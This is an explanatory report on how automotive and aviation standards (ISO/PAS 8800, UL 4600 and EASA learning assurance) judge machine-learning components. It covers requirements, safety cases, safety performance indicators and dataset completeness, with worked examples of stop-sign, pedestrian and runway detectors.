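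Hawkins (2025) works through an example for the British standards body BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. A vehicle-level analysis sets the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs the car is expected to encounter over that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car encountered 500 signs, the permitted probability would be 0.2%.

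The car sees each sign in many camera frames and needs enough distance to stop comfortably. Hawkins derives three requirements from these considerations, but doesn't show the arithmetic. The first requires the component to correctly detect and locate a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The second limits false detections, and the third requires the detected position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

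A detector that meets the 95% requirement could still miss too many signs, because its errors may not be independent from frame to frame. If they were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a detector could also recognise 95 out of 100 signs in every frame where they appear and never recognise the other five, perhaps because they are faded. If each sign appeared in equally many frames, this detector would meet the requirement but miss 5% of signs, 25 times the limit in the example. Developers would need a further requirement for each sign, or for each condition that makes signs hard to read.

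The second requirement is worded ambiguously. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the component must be right in more than 99% of these frames, but a literal reading would allow it to be wrong in 99% of them. Even with a 1% error rate, a component processing 30 frames a second would detect a false stop sign on average about every three seconds, so later software must combine several frames before the car brakes.

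ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to link each refined requirement to a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. An assessor can check these links, which a list of weights does not provide. If the AI system fails to meet a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team might then restrict where the car can drive itself or add a second source of information, such as a map.

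ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that vehicle engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that existing standards don't make this possible for level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. If nobody can justify the 95% target, proving that the network meets it doesn't show that the car is acceptably safe.

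### Datasets, tests and the assurance argument

ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets a life cycle similar to the one ISO 26262 gives programs. Developers analyse how the data could contribute to a hazard, write requirements for the dataset, design and build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it. For the stop-sign detector, they might find that the images contain no signs half hidden by branches. They would then specify how many such images they need at various distances, and collect and label them. Finally, they would verify that the finished dataset matches the specification and validate that it suits the network's intended use on real roads.

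The specification also calls for confidence in the tools used to train and evaluate the model. If a labelling program marks every partly hidden stop sign as "no sign", the mistake can affect the model's weights without appearing in the inference code.

Developers test the AI component on its own, then as part of the AI system, and then validate the system's safety. Skoglund and colleagues list suitable methods, such as measuring performance with a stated confidence interval, adding noise to the inputs and searching for inputs likely to cause errors. Simulated images can supply rare cases, but developers have to show that results on simulated images correspond to results on real ones. If a test fails, developers look for the cause in the requirements, the dataset or the model's design.

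All this evidence goes into an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI system. For the stop-sign detector, the developers would have to explain why the three requirements are sufficient, why the test images represent the roads in question, and why the measured results show that the network meets the requirements. They can combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. Once the vehicles are in use, the developers re-evaluate the argument periodically, because road signs and traffic change. A retrained model has to be validated and approved again.

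### A battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues applied the two standards to a network that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, the percentage of its capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. This can cause overheating and, in extreme cases, thermal runaway, in which the battery's own heat keeps raising its temperature. The network uses 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The sensors that take these readings are simple compared with cameras or radar, so the researchers did not need ISO 21448.

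The researchers proposed pairing the network with a simple conventional monitor. It reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output to prevent thermal runaway. Developers would build the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. The researchers warn that some safety requirements still apply to the network unless the monitor can intervene for every way the network might fail.

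ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, including readings that are out of range, offset, oscillating or stuck at a plausible value. The researchers treated the estimator as a sensor and divided the measures against these failures between the monitor and the network. This left the network's developers with three tasks: detecting abnormal behaviour during operation, comparing the output with expected answers for test patterns, and checking the response to invalid inputs.

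They then tried one form of test, fault injection. A computer stores each input as a row of 64 bits. The researchers forced a single bit to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a battery discharge and compared the resulting estimates with those from correct data. They did this at each value for 62 bits in each of the three inputs, a total of 372 combinations. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by current and then temperature faults. But bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, even though they affected the estimates least when they were in the temperature data. The size of an input error was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the estimates, and the researchers had to run the network to measure that effect.

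Conventional software could easily catch some of these faults. The inputs had been scaled to between 0 and 1, and forcing the eleventh bit to 1 turns a value of 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would reject. Forcing the same bit to 0 turns 0.8 into 0.2, which looks like a normal reading. To catch this error, the software would have to compare the reading with earlier ones or with another sensor.

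The experiment covers only a small part of what an assurance argument would need. The researchers used one existing network, trained on six discharge cycles and suited to room temperature, and had no charging data, although overcharging is the main hazard. They altered the scaled inputs, whereas a real sensor fault would affect the raw readings, and they left testing the monitor for future work. The study is most useful as an example of how to divide the work between the standards, and it does not establish that the battery system is safe.

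### The missing ASIL table

ISO 26262 lists the methods it recommends at each ASIL. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, says that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how AI systems should achieve ASIL compliance. A team whose sign detector has inherited ASIL B can't look up in ISO/PAS 8800 which tests it needs beyond those for ASIL A.

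ISO/PAS 8800 asks each project to make its own argument because ISO considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk. The introduction, published two months before CARIAD's complaint, gives a general justification that applications of AI and their safety requirements vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly.

CARIAD proposes adding three phases to the life cycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase would have to produce results with defined properties, such as robustness and interpretability. Developers would use more effective test methods to reach a higher ASIL, an idea taken from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, which grades methods by rigour. CARIAD reports that Volkswagen teams already use its approach and that one team used it to find gaps in its training data.

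It is hard to know which methods are more effective. A committee writing such a table in 2018 might well have included neuron coverage, which turned out in later experiments to be a poor sign of errors. CARIAD's article supports its proposal with comments from Volkswagen developers and gives no measurements of how many dangerous errors each method finds. ISO's caution is therefore reasonable, but without common thresholds, two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same network, and a manufacturer has considerable freedom to choose the evidence that suits it.

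### Revisions since publication

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on the safety of complete automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publication.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two projects for new parts of the specification. Instead, on 7 October 2026, it registered two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI technology. ISO intends later parts to add more detailed requirements for particular methods such as machine learning, so any measures graded by ASIL would probably appear there.

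The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, with the same scope as the 2022 edition. The international working group on AI safety has also started two technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The project pages of DIN, the German standards body, list 2 June 2026 as the start date for both. The second report could help developers choose tests for a network, but ISO technical reports do not set requirements.

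## How does UL 4600 judge a learned component?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to argue that its own AI system is safe. UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, calls for such an argument about a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. Most of its nearly 300 pages list what the argument must address.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit US standards organisation, started work on UL 4600 soon after the Uber crash in Tempe. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the head of Edge Case Research, an engineering company specialising in autonomous system safety, spoke at a UL event a month after the crash, and a UL manager then raised the idea of a standard with him. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and then Edge Case's chief technology officer, became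 the lead technical contributor. The 31 experts who approved the text included people from Uber, Aurora, an insurer, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety.

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. The current third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard's scope excludes how well a person supervises the vehicle (UL, 2023), so it would not cover the distracted operator's part in the Tempe crash.

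### Rules for the argument

Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that "we're standardizing the safety case", not the product. Developers can use whatever sensors, computers and algorithms they like. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a hazard log but not the V model. UL sets no pass/fail criteria, and the standard does not specify how much risk society should accept. UL told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that its usual prescriptive approach is not practical for products that use machine learning.

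*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives a small example of the argument developers have to write instead. The main claim is "System avoids pedestrians". It rests on three narrower claims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them. Each needs evidence, such as tests, analysis or simulation. A camera network would normally come under the detection claim.

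### Prompts and exceptions

Chapters 5 to 17 contain numbered requirements called clauses. The clauses contain more detailed points called prompt elements, or prompts. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five classes of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall, which describes a known mistake.

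Clause 6.5.1, for example, covers ways of reducing risk. Under one of its highly recommended prompts, developers use early warning measurements to estimate the remaining risk, compare those estimates with what later happens on the road, and correct them. Developers can depart from this if they give a good reason. A company with three slow shuttles might argue that it will never have enough incidents for a meaningful comparison. If the prompt were required, the company could omit it only if the prompt could not apply to the vehicle, as a prompt about training data cannot apply to a vehicle without a learned component. If it were mandatory, the company could not omit it for any reason. If it were only recommended, the company would have to consider it but could decide against it.

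Developers can't skip a difficult prompt just by restricting where the vehicle drives. In UL's example, a vehicle's operational design domain excludes snow, but the safety case must still cover it because snow may fall unexpectedly during a trip. The developers argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and show that snow is so rare in the area that the risk from these stops is acceptable. If the camera network was never trained on images of snow, they would also need evidence that the vehicle will detect snow before the network makes a dangerous mistake.

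Koopman describes the prompts as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. In SOTIF terms, a prompt can move a scenario from unknown to known. Without the prompt, a team with no tyre treads in its training images might not discover the omission until a vehicle hit a tread.

### Data, robustness and retraining

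Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of UL 4600 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes clause 8.4.1 from the public draft, which is almost identical to the first edition. Under this clause, developers must support the claim that perception works acceptably well by measuring at least the false negative rate (real objects that the system misses) and the false positive rate (objects it reports that aren't there). The clause doesn't test the size of the program or prescribe how low either rate must be.

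Both rates depend on the labels in the test data. The scope of UL 4600 includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including training and test data. Suppose a set of test images shows 10,000 pedestrians, and the labellers overlook 100 who are wearing dark clothes at night. The network misses the same 100 and 50 of the others. Its measured miss rate is 50 out of 9,900, or 0.5%, but its true miss rate is 1.5%. If the network had detected the unlabelled pedestrians, the test would have counted them as false positives. Developers therefore need evidence about the labelling as well as the network, for example from a second team that independently labels a sample of the images.

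Developers also have to consider how the network responds when its inputs vary. UL 4600's scope covers operation with inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data. When Pei and colleagues darkened an image slightly, the driving network they were testing turned towards a guardrail. That network would have done well on average over ordinary daylight images. A claim that it is robust to changes in light would need results over a range of brightness.

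A retrained network needs new evidence. Clause 14.6.2 requires developers to reduce the risks of software updates, and Ratiu and colleagues point out that the standard also requires them to record which version of a component each safety measurement belongs to. If a fleet receives new weights on 1 June, the miss rate from May was measured on a network the vehicles no longer use.

### An indicator for a pedestrian detector

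A safety case may be wrong even after careful review, because its writers overlooked something or made an assumption that turns out to be false on the road. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold that bears on a claim in the safety case. When the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developers have to find out why. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and on where it drives.

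Suppose a robotaxi has a lidar and a neural network that processes camera images. Its safety case supports the claim "Detects pedestrians" with a more specific claim that the network detects at least 99% of pedestrians before they are within 40 metres. The safety performance indicator (SPI) is the percentage of lidar-tracked pedestrians that the network fails to detect before they are that close, and its threshold is 1%.

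In one month the fleet encounters 20,000 such pedestrians, and the network misses 260 of them, or 1.3%. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true miss rate were 1% and the misses were independent, the expected number of misses would be 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. The claim is therefore false, even though the lidar detects all 260 people and nobody is hurt.

The developers then look at when the misses happened:

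| Conditions | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at dusk | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| All others | 18,000 | 80 | 0.4% |

The developers could stop the service when it rains at dusk, collect more images from those conditions and retrain the network. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides from Edge Case, list training data as a possible root cause to fix after an SPI alert. The developers would also have to check every other part of the safety case that relied on the 99% figure.

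Ratiu and colleagues distinguish leading indicators, such as this miss rate, from lagging ones, such as the number of collisions. UL does not accept lagging indicators alone, since they reveal a problem only after an incident. They are also hard to interpret when incidents are rare. In an example from Koopman and Kane, the budget is one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. After 50 million kilometres, a fleet that exactly meets this budget has a 39% chance of at least one incident, so a single incident is only weak evidence that a fleet exceeds the budget. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so three would be strong evidence.

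The pedestrian indicator has a serious gap, because it doesn't count a person whom both the lidar and the camera network miss. Ratiu and colleagues warn more generally that a claim can be false even when its SPI is not violated. They add that a safety case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator, and that a warning may come too late for the developers to act. They propose a second layer of indicators to detect, for instance, a loss that no lower-level SPI had predicted. This would help developers improve the set of indicators, but only after the loss.

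### A place for code metrics

UL 4600 accepts code-level evidence. UL lets developers take credit for conformance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over such documents, none of which it requires. Koopman and Kane even include unit test coverage and significant defects per thousand lines of code among the values an SPI can use.

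But a value counts as an SPI only if it bears on a particular claim, which limits what coverage can support. For the 13-line digit reader, 100% branch coverage is modest evidence that the inference code computes the network's formula correctly, but no evidence that the network reads digits correctly. Under ISO 26262, a team can report coverage because the standard calls for it. In a UL 4600 safety case, the team must write down what claim the number is meant to support. This makes a mismatch easier to notice but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

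### Conformance and safety

Experts from the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly checks whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace its claims to their evidence. According to Koopman's FAQ, this assessor can be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

For the pedestrian detector, the assessor would check that the 99% claim has supporting evidence, an indicator and a clear link to the claim above it. Judging whether 99% is high enough is more a matter of technical substance, and is mainly the responsibility of people on the team that built the vehicle.

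A favourable assessment means the safety case conforms to UL 4600. It does not certify the vehicle as safe. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and says the lists of prompts are incomplete. Companies receive no certificate and don't have to announce the result. Koopman points out that an acceptably safe vehicle will still have some crashes.

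### Discretion and confidentiality

UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk after mitigation, as defined by the safety case. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, acknowledge that this gives its writers latitude. One company could require its network to detect 99% of pedestrians and another 95%, and both could conform. Supporters reply that nobody yet knows the right figure for every design, and that each company has to defend its choice. The reply has some merit, since ISO gave much the same reason for leaving numerical limits out of ISO/PAS 8800. But this latitude makes conformance a poor basis for comparing two vehicles.

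The definition also concerns the vehicle's overall risk, and one highly recommended prompt is to add up the individual risks. A total can hide a danger to a small group. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians. If its miss rate for wheelchair users rises from 0.1% to 5%, the overall rate rises only to about 0.105%. Developers can write a separate claim for wheelchair users, with its own indicator. They have good reason to do so for a learned detector, because wheelchair users may be rare in the training data.

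In the presentation *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) notes that safety cases usually justify a specific use in a specific environment, and asks who deals with a vehicle that has left that environment. UL's treatment of unexpected snow is a partial answer.

The method also depends heavily on the assessor's knowledge. If a developer offered 100% neuron coverage as evidence of robustness, the argument would pass an audit of completeness, because it has a claim, a number and a link between them. An assessor who knew the experiments on neuron coverage would object, but one who did not might accept it. SPIs offer some protection, because a high miss rate on the road would contradict the claim even if the assessor had accepted it.

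Outsiders can seldom check a safety case, because UL doesn't require developers to show it to the public or other companies, and the assessment report gives the degree of conformance without the contents. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make engineers more willing to record weaknesses. Developers can choose to publish more, as Uber did in 2019 with the framework of its safety case. A framework shows which claims a company intends to support, but readers need the evidence to judge whether it has succeeded.

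### Use by driverless operators

UL 4600 is voluntary, and UL Standards & Engagement accepts that companies may treat it as guidance instead of a certification programme. The organisation names Waymo and Aurora as developers that refer to UL 4600 in their safety documents, which is a weaker statement than claiming to conform to it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard". *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026), written in part by engineers at Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, Torc Robotics, assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262 and the overarching safety case to UL 4600.

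Regulators have taken an interest in UL 4600 but have not adopted it as a general rule. The US Department of Transportation had a seat on the panel that approved the first edition. Its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), discussed the standard in a 2020 notice, in which it asked for views on regulating automated driving. UL excludes government regulations from the standard's scope.

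The most detailed public account of an outside review concerns Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the southern United States. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* (2026) reports that Edge Case spent three months comparing the company's safety case with UL 4600, ISO 26262, NHTSA guidance and an industry framework. The reviewers examined the safety case's overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence, and concluded that it was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

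This is more than most developers have offered, but the reviewer was not a complete outsider. Edge Case, which helped create UL 4600, has Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, on its board. Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or reviewing or influencing the findings. The quoted conclusion describes the quality of the safety case and gives no miss rate or threshold for any of the trucks' learned components.

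## What does aviation's learning assurance require of data and training?

UL 4600 requires developers to defend their training data but lets them choose how. Aviation regulators want to specify more of the work in advance. EASA, the European regulator, calls its approach learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as all the actions needed to ensure, with enough confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the learned component performs as well as required.

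According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA reasoned that assurance should be "shifted on the correctness and completeness/representativeness of the data" and on the learning itself. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "find the runway in rain" to particular weights, but a reviewer can trace it to an entry in a data specification, to the images that satisfy the entry, and to the test results on those images. If the reviewer finds no images of rain at dusk, someone has to collect them or forbid landings in those conditions.

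Judging a dataset only by its number of images would repeat the mistake of counting lines of code. A dataset of a million frames from sunny approaches to one airport is large, but it has no images of snow.

### Twice down and twice up

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean devised a process for learning assurance in a project that ended in March 2020, and filled in its later steps in a second project that ended in May 2021. Cima and colleagues describe both projects. The process adds a second V to the V model, forming a W, because developers have to verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft.

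Suppose the system uses a camera to find the runway during landing, like the landing guidance system in the 2020 project. Engineers first give the network its share of the system's requirements, using the ordinary methods for aircraft systems. One requirement might be to find the runway in 98% of the frames taken within four kilometres of it. The developers then collect, label and process images and divide them into training, validation and test sets.

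Before training, the development team also decides how to measure performance, which kinds of network to try, how to choose between them, and which computers and software to use. An assessor can then check the finished model against these decisions. If the team chose its performance measure after training, it could pick one on which its network happened to do well.

Developers alternate training with validation, which in machine learning means comparing versions of a model on images that were not used to train them. Engineers usually use the word more broadly, to mean checking that a system suits its purpose. After choosing a model, the developers measure its performance on the test images, study its failures and report them to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. If the network misses runways partly covered in snow, those engineers might prohibit its use in snow.

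In the second half of the W, the developers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check its accuracy, speed and memory use there. They also need an independent check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements. Finally, engineers verify the whole system as usual.

EASA calls the part of the system that goes through this process an ML constituent. The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines it as a bounded collection of hardware or software items, at least one of which contains a machine-learning model. In the landing system, the constituent could include the network, the code that crops each image and the code that converts the network's output into a runway position. Conventional processes apply down to the boundary of the ML constituent.

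NASA researchers compiled a list of evidence that covers much of the same ground. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, intended it to inform the FAA and the industry. The list includes:

- requirements that state the intended function, the safety constraints and the operating environment
- the model's performance, complexity and design, and the choice of learning algorithm
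- proof of the required performance during development, in the finished model and in the executable version
- the conversion of the model into that executable version
- its integration into the component and the aircraft system
- verification and validation of all these items

Measuring performance at three points helps a team find the cause of a loss in performance. If the runway detector finds 99% of runways during development and in its finished form, but only 95% on the aircraft's computer, the conversion probably caused the loss. Model complexity is also on the list, so aviation's evidence still includes size, but as one item among many, and it concerns the model instead of the code. Agogino and colleagues did not consider how much evidence would be enough at each level of criticality.

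### Sixteen combinations or 1,024

Developers cannot judge whether a dataset is complete until they have defined what it should contain. They do this with an operational design domain (ODD), a term EASA uses differently from the car industry. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain, and uses "ODD" only for the conditions in which the learned component must work.

The component's ODD needs more detail than the operational domain. The operational domain might specify "daylight, light rain", while the network's ODD also gives ranges for image brightness and for the runway's width in pixels. It should also include how often each value is likely to occur. One EASA objective requires developers to trace these parameters to any corresponding parameters of the operational domain. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA does not specify how to do any of this. They propose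 a step-by-step method and a table format, which they tried on a collision-avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, but this does not show that its list of parameters is complete.

Suppose the developers of the runway detector choose five parameters with four values each:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain, snow |
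| Distance | Under 1 km, 1–2 km, 2–3 km, 3–4 km |
| Runway markings | Fresh, faded, covered in tyre rubber, partly hidden |
| Surroundings | Fields, forest, city, water |

Five parameters with four values each have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires fewer images, because every value of each parameter only has to appear at least once with every value of each other parameter. The five parameters form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each image covers ten of these, one for each pair, so at least 16 images are needed. A mathematical design called an orthogonal array achieves pairwise coverage with exactly 16.

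Those 16 images include low sun with rain, rain with faded markings, and low sun with faded markings. They may not include all three together, when glare from the wet surface could hide what is left of the paint. Any three parameters have 64 combinations of values, and the 16 images contain only 16 of them. A network that fails only in one such combination therefore has a three in four chance of escaping. The developers can reduce this risk by covering combinations of three or four values as well:

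| Goal | Combinations needed | Share of three-value combinations included | Share of four-value combinations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 16 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Every three | 64 | 100% | 25% |
| Every four | 256 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

Testers of conventional software have good reason to rely on testing conditions in pairs. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures they studied in several kinds of program. This may not hold for a neural network that processes camera images, because its output depends on all the pixels at once.

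Even a dataset with all 1,024 combinations could miss important failures, because the developers may have left out a parameter. A closed runway with large crosses painted on it, or a straight road beside the runway, can fit any combination in the table. The component can also fail under only some of the conditions that a single value covers. "Low sun", for example, includes both a sun off to one side and one directly behind the runway.

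One image per combination of conditions is also too few toEstimate how well the network handles that combination. If the network misses 1% of runways in rain at dusk, a single image from those conditions has only a 1% chance of showing a miss. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developers need about 300 independent images. At 300 images per combination, they need 4,800 for the 16 pairwise combinations and 307,200 for all 1,024.

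### Completeness against representativeness

A complete dataset covers all the conditions in the ODD, while a representative one contains them in the proportions the aircraft will encounter. These aims conflict when a dangerous condition is rare. If 2% of landings are in snow and 10% are at night, and the two are independent, a representative set of 10,000 landing images contains about 20 of snow at night. Developers who want the network to learn this condition have to include more such images, which makes the dataset less representative.

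The mix of conditions in a test set affects how developers should read the results. Suppose a network misses 10% of runways in snow and 0.5% in other weather. On a test set split equally between snow and three other kinds of weather, it misses 2.9%. In service, where 2% of landings are in snow, it would miss about 0.7%. Developers can convert one figure into the other by weighting the miss rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs. But they have to know those frequencies, which may be different for an airline that flies other routes. If 20% of its landings were in snow, the same network would miss 2.4%.

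Labels need their own checks, especially when the same people or tools label both the training and test images. Suppose a labelling tool always marks the start of the runway 60 metres too far along. The network learns the mistake, and because the test labels contain it too, the measured error is close to zero. An aircraft that followed a normal three-degree approach to the wrong point would be about three metres too high. A second labeller using the same tool would not notice the mistake. The developers could instead check the labels by calculating where the runway should appear in each image, using its surveyed coordinates and the aircraft's recorded position.

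The test images also have to be independent of the training images. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second moves just over two metres between frames if its camera takes 30 a second. If developers shuffle all the frames and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test image has an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and the network could pass by memorising those neighbours. It is better to keep all the frames from a flight in the same set. If the system must work at airports that are not in the training data, it is better still to keep all the frames from an airport in the same set.

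A test set can also lose its independence through repeated use. Cima and colleagues corrected misleading wording in the 2020 report to clarify that the test set plays no part in choosing between models during training. They allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control. Suppose a team tests 20 networks on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best, although all 20 have a true error rate of 1%. Each should make about ten errors. If their errors are independent, there is roughly a three in four chance that the best one makes five or fewer. The team would then report an error rate of 0.5% or less for a network that is no better than the rest.

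### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's guidance sets objectives for data and training, but developers also need methods for meeting them. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for such methods in the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with 1.475 million euros from the European Union. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes trials on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

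The researchers reviewed over 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. None of the methods they tested could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors. All the methods were "fuzzy in the information they provide" and needed expert interpretation. The tests gave some useful results on tabular data and images but none on speech.

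One difficulty is that hardly any tools measure completeness or representativeness directly, so developers have to adapt more general measures such as entropy. For the four kinds of weather, with pᵢ as the share of images of kind i,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An equal split among the four kinds of weather scores 2 bits. A set with 97% clear weather and 1% of each other kind scores 0.24, yet it is perfectly representative if the weather on the route is clear 97% of the time. A set with 97% snow and 1% of each other kind would get the same score, so someone who knows the route has to decide which set is right. Galibert and colleagues make a similar point in general terms, that an objective estimate of representativeness requires already knowing the true distribution.

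ACAS Xu avoids part of this problem because its network replaces tables that list the correct advice for a finite set of situations. Developers can therefore check that the training data include every table entry, but they cannot do this for pictures of runways, which have no such table.

Galibert and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much worse a network might perform on new data than on its training data. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which is consistent with the difficulty that capacity-based bounds have with large networks. Two methods of compensating for unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation for ACAS Xu. They therefore recommend supplementing the bounds with simulation, statistical tests and analysis of the remaining errors.

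The last of these matters because an accuracy target doesn't limit which errors remain. The target for transcription was a word error rate of 10%, or an average of one wrong word in a ten-word instruction. That rate counts dropping "please" and changing "descend" to "ascend" as one error each, though only the first is harmless.

For robustness, the researchers compared field trials and expert judgement (empirical methods), measurements on chosen datasets (statistical methods) and mathematical proof (formal methods). EASA uses "stability" for consistent behaviour on normal inputs and "robustness" for behaviour on adverse ones. The researchers rated the methods in advance as follows:

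| Aim | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in rare, extreme cases | Only for very specific scenarios | Suitable | Possible in combination with statistics |
| Showing which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large models | Needs human effort | Possible by sampling | Possible only locally |

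"Locally" means that a proof usually covers only small changes around particular inputs, such as slight differences in the brightness of one runway image. The researchers conclude that developers should combine methods, and their experiments suggest that EASA's requirements for stability and robustness are workable. MLEAP gave developers a set of partial checks and a sensible order for using them, but it did not find a measurement that could work like a coverage percentage, with an agreed value at which the data are good enough.

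### Behaviour on unseen inputs

A developer could satisfy every data requirement and still have an unsafe network. Many different settings of the weights fit the same images, and training ends with one of them. Two networks trained on identical, well-documented data can both pass the test and still give different outputs for a new runway image. The records show that the training examples were suitable, but not what the network learned from them.

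EASA's 2021 guidance names performance on unseen operational data as the main challenge. Learning assurance covers the trained model as well as the dataset. Developers must test the model on independent data and show that it generalises and is robust. During flight, a monitor can check whether the camera images resemble those the developers planned for. Cima and colleagues consider this essential, because a guarantee of performance on new data holds only if those data come from the expected distribution. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how the operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service.

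This is reasonable support for a claim about average performance. If the test images are an independent sample of future landings, a low error rate on them is direct evidence about those landings. The support is weaker for an individual image, and it still depends on the list of parameters. The closed runway with painted crosses may be in clear weather, at midday, among fields, so it lies inside the ODD on every parameter the developers wrote down. Unless someone thought of closed runways, the test set may contain none. A monitor that compares whole images with the training data might flag this one because of the crosses, or might score it as similar to the training data.

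EASA's framework has a separate part for reducing the remaining risk, where developers can limit the effects of the network's mistakes.

### Drafts, proposals and approvals

EASA's guidance on machine learning is not yet a settled set of rules. The agency published its first guidance in 2021 and Issue 02 of the concept paper in March 2024. EASA states that Issue 02 is not definitive or detailed guidance, although the agency can apply it to an individual certification project. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where a person may not be present. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and still labels this issue as proposed.

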